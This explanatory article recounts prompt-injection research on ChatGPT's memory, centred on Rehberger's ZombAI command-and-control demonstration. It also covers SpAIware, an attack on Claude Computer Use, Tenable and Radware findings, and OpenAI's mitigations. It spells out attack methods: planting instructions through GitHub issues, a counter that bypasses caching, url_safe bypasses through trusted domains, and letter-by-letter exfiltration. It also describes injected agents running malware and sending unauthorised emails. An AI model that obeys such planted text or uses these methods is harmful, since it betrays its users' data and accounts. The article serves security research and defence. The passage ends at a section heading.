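# ZombAI: the 2025 demonstration of remote control of ChatGPT through its memory

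## How ChatGPT's memory works and how outsiders could write to it

ZombAI is the security researcher Johann Rehberger's name for an AI assistant that follows an attacker's instructions. In *AI Domination*, published on his own blog, Embrace The Red, on 6 January 2025, he showed that text on a web page could write an instruction into the long-term memory of a ChatGPT account. ChatGPT would then keep fetching new instructions for that account from pages he controlled.

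The attack was possible because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, and because in 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that the model could write to without anyone's approval.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. In a ChatGPT conversation, those earlier tokens include OpenAI's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and any web pages or files the assistant has opened. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

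*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may well comply, because the line is as much a part of its input as the recruiter's request. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input separately so that the database never executes it, but language models have no equivalent separation.

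Security researchers call the trick prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, in which an attacker puts instructions in outside content, such as a web page or document, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's chat, only for the victim's assistant to read that content.

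Developers label the parts of a model's input with markers that show, for example, where the user's turn begins or where a web page's text starts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much these labels matter inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so the classifier could learn only the labels' effect. When they ran it on a conversation about gardening, style outweighed the labels. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The same measure also predicted security failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found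 the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

There is also a mathematical argument that no amount of training will close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, suppose that someone must guess, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can reach is

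P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of representations) to 1 (the two never overlap). The guess is perfect only at TV = 1. At the model's input layer that is out of the question, since a word like "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it. In the deeper layers context has altered the vectors, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it; the gardening experiment is better evidence on that point than the theorem is.

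From this they conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its privileged actions depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how an attacker has encoded it. They count writing to memory among those actions. The result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply where something outside the model decides whether to save a memory.

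Recent evidence on how often prompt injection succeeds is mixed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks written by people in a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then had 16 cooperating AI agents search for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 66 scenarios, and none of the other six models did so in more than 10. Google had switched off the defences that surround its models in its products, so these figures describe the models alone. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), as quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

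### Persistence and remote control before ChatGPT had a memory

An ordinary prompt injection ends with the conversation. An attack has persistence if it outlasts the conversation it began in. Command and control (C2) is a channel through which an attacker keeps sending new orders to a compromised system. Both terms come from conventional malware, and Greshake and colleagues had already shown both with a language model in 2023.

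They built a mock chat application on GPT-4 and gave it a small store for notes. In one run, the model saved part of an injection there. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it resumed following the attacker's instruction to talk like a pirate. In a separate run, they started with a model already under the attacker's influence and had it collect new commands from a mock server. The application could not reach real websites, and they did not combine the two runs into one attack. Still, the runs contained the main parts of ZombAI almost two years earlier, except for a widely used product with a memory.

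### The memory tool

Sources date the start of ChatGPT's memory to February, May or September 2024, depending on which stage of the rollout they count as the start. On 13 February, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small share of free and paying users. OpenAI turned the feature on for all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024). This is probably why Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) gives May as the starting date. Free, Team and Enterprise users got the feature on 5 September.

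A day after the first announcement, the programmer Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, which described a new tool called "bio". Tools let the model trigger actions outside its own text. To save a note, the model addresses a message to bio, and the application stores it. In every later conversation, the application adds the stored notes to the model's input under the heading "model set context", without changing the model itself.

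Rehberger, who also extracted the prompt, found that section at the end of the system prompt. A sentence from a stranger's web page, once ChatGPT has saved it, can therefore appear in each new chat beside OpenAI's own instructions. ChatGPT loaded the saved notes every time, whereas in the 2023 mock-up the user had to ask for them.

Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself", in OpenAI's words. Either way, ChatGPT saved the memory without asking for approval. Rehberger noted in his paper that OpenAI had decided not to require approval. After saving a memory, ChatGPT displayed the notice "Memory updated", which users could click to see what it had stored. OpenAI's page lists the notice under its September update, but Thurrott quotes the company announcing it on 29 April, so it was in place when Rehberger ran his tests. Memory was on by default, and deleting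 a chat did not delete the memories saved from it.

### The tests of May 2024

Rehberger tried three routes to test whether text from a third party could trigger the bio tool. He reported the results in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*.

Rehberger could write to ChatGPT's memory through a Google document. ChatGPT had just become able to open files from a user's Google Drive, and when he mentioned in a chat a document that contained planted instructions, ChatGPT saved each of its bullet points as a memory. It then recalled and used them in a new conversation. His earliest successful demonstration used an uploaded image. He could create dozens of false memories at once, and a simple injection could also delete all the real ones.

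With web browsing, however, ChatGPT fetched his page but did not call the memory tool, even though injections through the browser had been easy in the past. Further testing ruled out his first suspicion, a real security control such as a rule that blocks all tool calls once outside text has entered the chat. When he combined the memory request with a request for an image, ChatGPT saved the memory two or three times. Deferring the memory request to a later turn of the conversation also worked a few times but was "flaky". Whatever OpenAI had added seemed to depend on how the model judged the text, which different wording could change.

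The browsing route soon became more reliable. In a follow-up, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger described web pages that added or deleted memories "close to 100%" of the time. He gave no count of trials, so the figure is one tester's impression of a handful of pages over a short period, but it does show that the attack was possible. He explained that the web page, the user's words, the system prompt and the memories all lay inside a single trust boundary, so there was no check between the text OpenAI had reason to trust and the text it did not.

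OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He wrote that he would have liked to know why. OpenAI may have reasoned that no code had malfunctioned and that the model had merely followed text it should have ignored. Rehberger objected that the outcome is what matters. Security practice protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and integrity means that nobody alters the data without authority. In this attack, a stranger could add to a user's stored profile or erase it, and the change would affect all later conversations.

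A confirmation prompt before each save is an ordinary software control and does not depend on a better model. Rehberger supported the case for one with Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, in which a single planted memory made ChatGPT answer every request with a false maintenance message until the user found and deleted it. This loss of availability lasted across chats. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty programme that accepts reports of third-party prompt injection even if they do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

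Like Rehberger, Schwartzman (2024) saw the danger. In June, *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* proposed using the memory to collect personal information over time. One injection would have ChatGPT record any hint of, for example, the user's age, and another, perhaps a month later, would have it send the answer to the attacker. (Sending a user's private data to an attacker is called data exfiltration.) Schwartzman's working demonstrations covered only the sending, and the victim had to paste the attacker's text into the chat each time. OpenAI's bug-reporting channel marked his report "non applicable".

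### SpAIware

Rehberger's next attack needed only one infection. He reported it to OpenAI in June 2024 and published it that September in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack combined the memory tool with a data-leak vulnerability he had first reported in April 2023, before ChatGPT had memory.

The leak works through images. ChatGPT can include a picture in its answer by writing the picture's web address, and the app loads the picture from there. If an injection makes ChatGPT write an address on the attacker's server with the user's words added to the end, the app sends those words to the server when it requests the picture. The attacker can then read them in the server's log. The picture can be invisible, so the user may not notice anything.

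OpenAI's defence was url_safe, a check on whether ChatGPT may open a web address or load an image from it. For images, the check ran in the app on the user's device, so each new app had to include it, and the macOS app released in 2024 did not.

On that app, the attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document. Text in it triggered the bio tool, which saved a memory containing an instruction to attach the conversation to an image address in every answer. Each new chat then began with that instruction in the model's input, and the app sent the attacker what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied. Closing or deleting the chat did not stop the leak. Before the memory feature, the same leak would have exposed only the conversation in which the injection occurred.

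Rehberger showed this from end to end on video, using his own account as the victim. The text on his website stopped working in July, but he found a replacement, so OpenAI's changes to the model in those months had not blocked the method itself. The company's September patch closed the image channel in the macOS app, but websites and documents could still write memories.

SpAIware's instructions, to copy the conversation and send it to a particular address, were fixed when the memory was planted. The attacker could receive conversations for as long as the memory lasted, but could give ChatGPT a different task only by luring the user to another poisoned page. In the September post, Rehberger mentioned a C2 channel for updating the instructions only as "technically" possible.

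## The January 2025 demonstration, step by step

By early October 2024, Rehberger had built the command channel that his SpAIware post had mentioned as a possibility, and he reported it to OpenAI. That December he presented it at Black Hat Europe, a security conference in London. ITSPmagazine's *Black Hat Announces Content Lineup for Black Hat Europe 2024* (2024) lists his talk, "SpAIware & More", among the highlights of 41 briefings. Black Hat (2024) scheduled the briefings to start on 11 December. Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published the written account on 6 January 2025.

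Almost everything known about the attack comes from that account, in which one researcher describes, with screenshots, his own test of one product. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) later divided the attack into stages in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, but they worked from his post and ran no experiments. They date the attack to October 2024, when he reported it to OpenAI, rather than to when he made it public.

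### Planting the instruction

The attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to look at an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An issue is a page for a bug report or a suggestion, and on most public projects anyone with a GitHub account can open one. Rehberger wrote that a different website, an image or a PDF could also have carried the infection.

The issue contained text that made ChatGPT save a note with its memory tool. In the note, Rehberger instructed ChatGPT to follow a short routine whenever a new conversation started or it received a greeting such as "hello". ChatGPT was to add one to a stored number, save the result, and open the GitHub page with the new number in its address. It was then to find the orders after a marker word and carry them out without otherwise mentioning the page. Rehberger also labelled the note as the highest-priority memory. He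 ended the text in the issue with a request for a ten-word poem about bugs in source code, presumably so the user would get a harmless-looking answer.

All of this was plain English. The user's device ran no new program, and ChatGPT had to interpret the routine afresh each time.

From then on, the user only had to keep using ChatGPT, which loaded the planted note into every new chat like any other memory.

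Rehberger planned for ChatGPT to check for new orders once a day. For the demonstration, he had it check at every new conversation or greeting instead. Even a daily check would have required the user to open a chat that day, because a saved memory has no effect until then.

### The counter

ChatGPT cached web pages, which means it kept a copy of each page it fetched and reused that copy for later requests to the same address. This ruled out the simplest design, a single page at a fixed address that the attacker could edit to change the orders, because ChatGPT would have kept reading the old orders after its first visit.

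Rehberger solved this by changing the address every time. GitHub numbers a project's issues consecutively and includes the number in each issue's address. He wrote his orders in a series of issues, and the note in ChatGPT's memory included a counter that tracked the latest issue ChatGPT had read.

In the version Rehberger published, the stored value was 9. When the user started the next conversation, ChatGPT raised the value to 10, saved it, and opened issue 10, which it had never fetched and so could not have cached. In the conversation after that, it would save 11 and open issue 11. Rehberger was impressed that ChatGPT could keep track of a variable, since OpenAI had built the memory for facts about users.

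The counter also made the attack easier to notice. Each check-in raised the number by saving a memory, which should have produced the "Memory updated" notice. A user who clicked on the notice could have read the planted note.

ChatGPT and the attacker could also get out of step. If ChatGPT opened an issue before the attacker had written it, it would find no instructions, and the counter would already have moved past that number, so the attacker had to keep writing issues in advance. If ChatGPT opened the right issue but failed to save the new number, it would return to the same issue next time and repeat the old instructions. These problems follow from the design, but Rehberger did not report running into them.

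### The orders

The first order Rehberger showed changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. When a later order arrived, the memory described the user as Neo, aged 102, living in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. Earlier orders from the GitHub pages had planted all of these false details.

The later instruction told ChatGPT to use DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, to draw a picture based on whatever it remembered about the user. The picture matched the invented profile. Rehberger guessed that the planted age explained the hair colour in the picture.

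Earlier in 2024, Embrace The Red had already published a web page that made ChatGPT draw its memories as soon as a user asked ChatGPT to open it, with a warning that personal information might end up in the image. In the new demonstration, the instruction came from a page the user had never asked to see, and the picture used false memories that the same attacker had planted. An attacker could therefore build a profile over several conversations and use it later.

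Rehberger concluded that the server "basically can fully remote control" the ChatGPT instance. He wrote that instructions from the server could call any of ChatGPT's tools, and he demonstrated this with the memory, the browser and the image generator. The attacker could only make ChatGPT do things it could already do, in the user's account and while the user was chatting, and gained no control over the user's computer.

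### How orders came in

For remote control, ChatGPT must be able to reach the attacker's pages as well as store a planted note, and url_safe existed partly to block that access. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it into a message. The page that caused the infection could pass the check this way, but the later pages could not, because ChatGPT assembled their addresses itself from the note and the counter, in chats where the user might have typed only "hello".

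While looking for a way around OpenAI's url_safe check, Rehberger found that it approved GitHub. Anyone can publish text there, so he put the orders in GitHub issues and needed no server of his own. Approving the site did not protect users from harmful text that a stranger had posted on one of its pages.

### How data went out

Rehberger could send orders to ChatGPT through this channel, but he could not get the user's data back. OpenAI's September patch had closed the image channel that SpAIware used. ChatGPT could still have sent the user's words to GitHub by adding them to the end of a GitHub address and requesting that page, but only Microsoft can read GitHub's server logs.

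Rehberger therefore needed another site, and Embrace The Red lists three conditions for it. The site had to pass url_safe. It had to accept data in an ordinary request for a page or image, because those were the only requests ChatGPT would make. And the attacker had to be able to see what the site received.

Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's service for storing files online, met all three. Each customer gets a web address under Microsoft's domain windows.net, which url_safe accepted, and can read the log of requests to that address. Rehberger opened a storage account and changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it sent information there. The information then appeared in his log. Microsoft also owns GitHub, and for this purpose the only important difference between the two services was who could read the logs.

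Besides Azure, apache.org also worked. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* named it as another trusted domain whose logs Johann Rehberger could inspect.

The security company Tenable also found a similar flaw and reported it to OpenAI on 10 December 2024, the day before the Black Hat briefings began. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), url_safe always accepted addresses on bing.com, some of which redirect to other websites. Tenable's researchers learned of Rehberger's talk and post only after sending the report, and credited both. Their finding supports his claim that an attacker could get around url_safe by using a trusted domain, but they did not test the planted memory, the counter or the orders from his attack.

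### The other ZombAI

Rehberger first used the name for a different attack, on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, a test version of a feature that lets the model Claude operate a computer. Claude looks at screenshots to decide what to do and can also run commands. Rehberger published *ZombAIs* on Embrace The Red on 24 October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released the feature.

For this attack Rehberger used Sliver, a ready-made C2 system. He generated a small program that connects any computer running it to his server, and put the program online. His first attempts to have Claude download the file with a typed command failed because Claude objected to the untrusted address. He then tried a web page with a one-sentence request to download and launch a "Support Tool". Claude clicked the link and, when the file wasn't in the downloads folder, searched the computer for it. Claude then changed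 the file's permissions so that it could run, and started it. The computer connected to Rehberger's server, which let him run commands on the computer. At the end of the post he wrote that he would call compromised AI systems ZombAIs from then on, and about ten weeks later he used the name for ChatGPT.

In the Claude attack, prompt injection only got the malware onto the computer. An ordinary program then carried out the attacker's commands, and could have continued even if the user had never opened Claude again. In the ChatGPT attack, ChatGPT itself read and carried out every command, and antivirus software on the user's device would have had no malicious file to find. The ChatGPT attack also gave the attacker less, because a command line on someone's computer allows far more than the tools in a ChatGPT account. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* treats the Claude attack as a separate scenario.

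### Was it the foundation of a botnet?

A botnet is a large group of compromised computers controlled by one operator. Rehberger wrote that his demonstration established "the foundational elements of a novel kind of botnet", with many ChatGPT instances reporting to one central system. *Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, 2023), a set of slides for the 2023 Black Hat conference in the United States, had already listed botnets of language models among future attacks, with a question mark after the term.

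For a single account, the evidence is good: one success is enough to prove that lasting control with changeable orders was possible.

He did not show a botnet in operation, and he reported no victims and no run with many accounts. Brodt and colleagues also found no lateral movement, which is the spread of an attack from one system or user to others. An attacker would therefore have had to get every victim to open a malicious page with ChatGPT.

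The counter would also have made it awkward to control many accounts at once. Accounts with the same note would have read the same series of issues, but each at its own pace. In the version Rehberger showed, someone who opened ten chats a day would soon have been far ahead of someone who opened one a week. Daily check-ins would have narrowed this gap but not closed it. An operator therefore could not have given all the accounts the same order at the same moment, as operators of conventional botnets do when they flood a website with traffic.

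It is also unclear how reliably ChatGPT would have followed the instructions on even one account, because Rehberger gave no success rate. Brodt and colleagues call the attack's persistence "guaranteed", which fairly describes how the note gets into each new chat, but the model still has to follow the note. The nearest figure, Rehberger's earlier "close to 100%" for changing memories from a web page, covered only a single step. At each check-in, ChatGPT had to recognise the trigger, update the number, open the matching page and follow the instructions on it. To illustrate, if each of these four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole check-in would work only about 81% of the time.

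Rehberger's later work suggests that this is a real problem for attackers. For Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, published in March 2026, he built a control server for AI agents that can act without waiting for a user, and called the result a "prompt-based botnet". One of these agents, OpenClaw, has a routine that runs every 30 minutes by default, and he planted his instructions there. One compromised agent eventually began to ignore the planted instructions entirely. Another found them while summarising its notes for the day. Sometimes an agent followed only part of them. These agents are not ChatGPT, but they too were following standing instructions in plain language. Rehberger again did not report how often the failures occurred.

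A botnet of ChatGPT accounts would also have had a weakness that ordinary botnets lack, because every account depends on OpenAI's servers. Conventional malware has to be removed by thousands of different computer owners, but OpenAI could have cut off all the infected accounts from their instructions at once by no longer trusting GitHub. ChatGPT would then also have had trouble opening GitHub pages for legitimate purposes. Rehberger says changes to url_safe stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat only around August 2025, about ten months after he reported them.

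## What OpenAI changed and what later tests of ChatGPT found

For the ZombAI attack to work, ChatGPT had to save an attacker's instruction to memory, open the attacker's pages to fetch orders, and send the user's data out. Most of OpenAI's known fixes dealt with sending data out. The company also put some limits on memory, but researchers found ways around them.

### The first fixes

Rehberger reported the image leak behind SpAIware in April 2023. OpenAI's first technical fix appeared that December, a day after he showed in a live demonstration that the leak still worked. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, ChatGPT's web app now checked each image's address with url_safe before loading the image.

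Some image addresses still passed url_safe. Rehberger tried 36 on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He couldn't tell why the address for "a" passed but the one for "d" didn't. He sent himself the word "hi" by having ChatGPT request one approved image per letter. This was slow and easy to notice, but two later attacks used the same idea.

A bigger problem was that only the web app ran the check at first. Rehberger pointed out in December 2023 that the iOS app lacked it, and suggested running it on OpenAI's servers to cover every app. The macOS and Android apps then shipped in 2024 with the same gap, according to Embrace The Red.

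OpenAI patched the macOS app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247, 17 months after the first report. Rehberger later wrote that the fix covered iOS too, but he gave no date for Android. The patch blocked the method SpAIware used to send data out but didn't prevent writing to ChatGPT's memory, so Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly and delete any they didn't recognise.

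### What Rehberger recommended

Rehberger made three recommendations when he reported ZombAI to OpenAI in October 2024, as he wrote in Embrace The Red.

The first was to ask users for confirmation before saving a memory. This would have given them a chance to stop the attack at the start. It would also have interrupted every later check-in, because ChatGPT had to save a new counter value each time.

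He also asked OpenAI to close the gaps in url_safe, which the attacker relied on to send commands to ChatGPT through GitHub and to get data out through Azure.

His third recommendation was to stop ChatGPT from calling tools automatically once a chat contained untrusted content. This would have prevented a web page from triggering the memory tool. It would have helped less if an account already had a planted memory. A new chat would have contained only that memory and the user's "hello", so ChatGPT could still have opened the attacker's page unless OpenAI also treated memories as untrusted. Once the page was open, the rule would have blocked any instruction from it that needed a tool, such as drawing a picture. It would also have blocked some ordinary requests, such as reading a recipe online and remembering the ingredients.

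The January 2025 post reports no fix for any part of the ZombAI chain.

### The August 2025 retest

When Rehberger examined url_safe again in 2025, some of the gaps he had reported in October 2024 were still open, including the one for Azure. He wrote in Embrace The Red that this made a new attack quick to build.

The same gap now exposed more data because, in April 2025, OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as saved memories. Its system prompt included material from recent conversations, and Rehberger used a malicious PDF to make ChatGPT copy that material into an image address on his Azure account. Unlike SpAIware, which could collect only what the user typed after the infection, this attack took material from earlier conversations in one go and didn't have to plant a memory first.

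Rehberger did not repeat the planted note, the counter or the GitHub orders, so the retest shows only that data could still get out. He withheld the text of the injection because the problem had not been fixed. He also noticed that the url_safe check was no longer visible in the app, which suggested that OpenAI had moved it to its servers, as he had proposed in 2023. He asked OpenAI about the fix several times over a month and had received no update when he published.

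He also asked OpenAI to publish its list of trusted domains and to let business customers set their own. The url_safe changes that stopped his Black Hat attacks appear to have arrived around the time he published the retest.

### Tenable's tests

Tenable's researchers found that ChatGPT had a partial barrier between web pages and memory. ChatGPT used a second model to read pages. This model, identified in its own output as SearchGPT, had no access to the user's memories. In one test, the researchers saved a memory that every response should include emojis, but SearchGPT's text had none.

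An injection on a web page could take over SearchGPT, which had no private data to steal, but SearchGPT's answer went back into the main conversation. Tenable made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which read them as part of its own side of the conversation and followed them. The instructions could include saving a memory, so a web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory through SearchGPT.

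Tenable sent OpenAI the details on 30 December 2024. Its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists six requests for a status update between 12 January and 16 March 2025. OpenAI had not released a fix when Tenable published the advisory. Tenable also reported that url_safe always accepted Bing addresses. It asked for an update on that report six times up to 4 March and published that advisory before any fix.

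On 5 November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* presented both findings among seven weaknesses. Three were ways to deliver an injection: through a comment on a blog that the user asks ChatGPT to summarise, through a website that ChatGPT finds while answering a question, and through a link that opens ChatGPT and submits the attacker's text as the user's message. The other four were the Bing gap, the passing of instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT, a display bug that hid text from the user, and memory injection.

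With the search route, an attacker no longer had to persuade anyone to open a particular page. To test it, Tenable set up websites on obscure subjects, including one about a team called the LLM Ninjas, and waited for OpenAI to index them. When someone then asked ChatGPT about the team, it found the site and followed the hidden instructions there. Almost nothing else online would have matched the question, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could reach people who ask about popular subjects.

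Tenable also reproduced the main effect of SpAIware after OpenAI's patch. Its researchers planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak private information through Bing links with every answer. Nobody can add text to these links, so the researchers had Bing index a separate page for each letter and made ChatGPT spell out the data with links to those pages. The memory did not make ChatGPT fetch new instructions.

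Most of this work used ChatGPT 4o. Tenable says "several" of the attacks also worked on ChatGPT 5, and it shows screenshots of the phishing, comment and search attacks on the newer model. It shows the memory attack only on 4o. OpenAI worked with the researchers to fix some of the weaknesses, but Tenable does not say which.

### ZombieAgent

By September 2025, OpenAI had placed restrictions on memory itself. The security company Radware found two of them while testing attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside accounts such as Gmail or Google Drive. It published the results in January 2026 as *ZombieAgent*.

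Under the first restriction, ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had used a connector. This kept a malicious email from writing to memory. The second restriction prevented ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address that came from memory. ZombAI had got its instructions from addresses in a planted note, so this restriction appears to target the same step. Radware doesn't say when OpenAI introduced either restriction.

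The first restriction stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. Files that users shared in a chat could also still change memories. Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher who reported the attack, used such a file to plant two instructions. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find an email from the attacker with a certain subject line and follow the instructions in it. It was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

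The email carried the attacker's orders, as GitHub issues had in ZombAI. ChatGPT reached it through the user's Gmail connection, so the ban on web addresses from memory did not apply. An attacker could presumably have changed the orders by sending another email, but Radware describes the method only as a way to keep stealing data.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses, the method Rehberger's attacks had used to send data out. Babo got around this with a prepared address for each letter and digit, which ChatGPT opened one after another to spell out the stolen text. To keep the characters in order, he needed a separate set of addresses for each position, or 360 addresses for ten characters. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's device.

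Unlike ZombAI, ZombieAgent could also spread. One version of the malicious email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server. The server then sent the same email to those addresses.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses for bug reports. Three days later, Radware submitted an improved version and claimed a 100% success rate, but didn't say how many times it had tried. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day, which is stronger evidence that it worked than the claimed rate. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware doesn't describe the fix, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the rules on memory, the handling of links, or both.

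### How OpenAI now checks links

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains the company's current approach. OpenAI concluded that a list of trusted websites was not enough. Trusted sites can redirect to other sites, as Bing did in Tenable's attack, and a very strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

ChatGPT now checks the exact address. An OpenAI crawler records public web pages without access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already recorded an address, ChatGPT may open it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the chat is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT must try a different site or warn the user before opening it.

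This rule would have blocked Rehberger's Azure method, because an address ending in a user's private words would not be in the crawler's records, however reputable the domain. The rule protects less against incoming instructions, since an attacker can put them on a public page that the crawler has seen. OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions.

Its point about too many warnings is also the best argument against Rehberger's idea of having users confirm each memory. People who had to approve every saved detail might soon approve them all without reading them. But ChatGPT presumably saves memories much less often than it opens links, and a request to store a routine with a counter and a web address would stand out from ordinary memories, such as a note about someone's diet.

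OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that developers should limit the damage a successful injection can do, because they cannot expect to recognise every one. The post describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which used an email written like a routine message about staff changes. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI writes that filters for malicious text don't usually catch such attacks, because this is much like detecting a lie without knowing the context. It says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but gives no figures. If the model complies, the link check is supposed to detect that ChatGPT is about to send out information from the chat, and either block the request or show the user that information.

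OpenAI's own testing supports its view that the problem remains unsolved. In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model trained to find prompt injections against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and wrote that it expected to work on prompt injection for years.

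On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research reported another way to send ChatGPT commands, through a hidden channel between different ChatGPT accounts. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, when the victim sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it but also fetched a hidden command, carried it out and returned the result through the same channel. In the demonstration, the attacker received data from the victim's Gmail. According to the title of Check Point's report, the channel was inside ChatGPT's sandbox, a closed-off environment, so a check on web addresses would probably not have stopped it.

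### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for people who want stricter protection. It introduced the setting in February 2026 for organisations such as businesses and schools, and extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode applies fixed limits, so it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the limits the setting places on ChatGPT. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, may not show images in its normal answers, and cannot download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode, which let ChatGPT work through longer tasks on its own, are off. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections.

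Most of these limits make it harder to send data out. The browsing restriction also interferes with fetching orders, because ChatGPT cannot load a page the attacker has just written. But OpenAI acknowledges that stored pages and uploaded files can still contain injections. Lockdown Mode does not change memory, so a planted memory could still affect ChatGPT's answers. On its help page, OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and does not promise that the setting will stop every leak. Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through another part of the app, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

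Willison (2026) argued that the setting's existence implies ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the setting as a tool for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and said the loss of features was worthwhile for them.

### Memory in late 2026

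ChatGPT's memory no longer works the way it did when Rehberger attacked it. In 2024 it was a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version that runs in the background, builds a picture of the user from many past chats, and revises it over time. Users can read and correct a summary of that picture, and some can still switch back to the older list.

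Rehberger, Tenable and Radware published their tests before this change, and their attacks relied on ChatGPT saving a specific instruction. A background process that rewrites memories might drop or alter a planted instruction, but it might also pick up false information from an old chat without the user seeing a "Memory updated" notice. These tests do not show which is more likely.

Memory can also draw on more sources than before. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, says these can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Radware had found a rule that partly separated connectors from memory, and the help page does not say whether any of that separation remains.

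The page describes many ways to review memories after ChatGPT has stored them, but it doesn't include Rehberger's first recommendation, that users approve each memory beforehand. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, edit or delete items, and turn memory off. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists the past chats, files or emails it drew on. Neither this list nor the memory summary is complete, so a user who checks both could still miss something suspicious.

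Deleting a planted memory may not fully remove the information in it. OpenAI tells users to also delete the chat in which it arrived and any copies in files or connected apps. Temporary chats cannot create or change memories, but they can still use existing ones, including planted ones, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins.

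## What other assistants, surveys, experiments and field reports show

In the ZombAI demonstration, Rehberger tested only ChatGPT and did not measure the attack's success rate. Later demonstrations show that other assistants have the same weakness, and laboratory experiments measure how often such attacks succeed. There is also some evidence that people have tried memory injection on real users.

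### Gemini's saved memories

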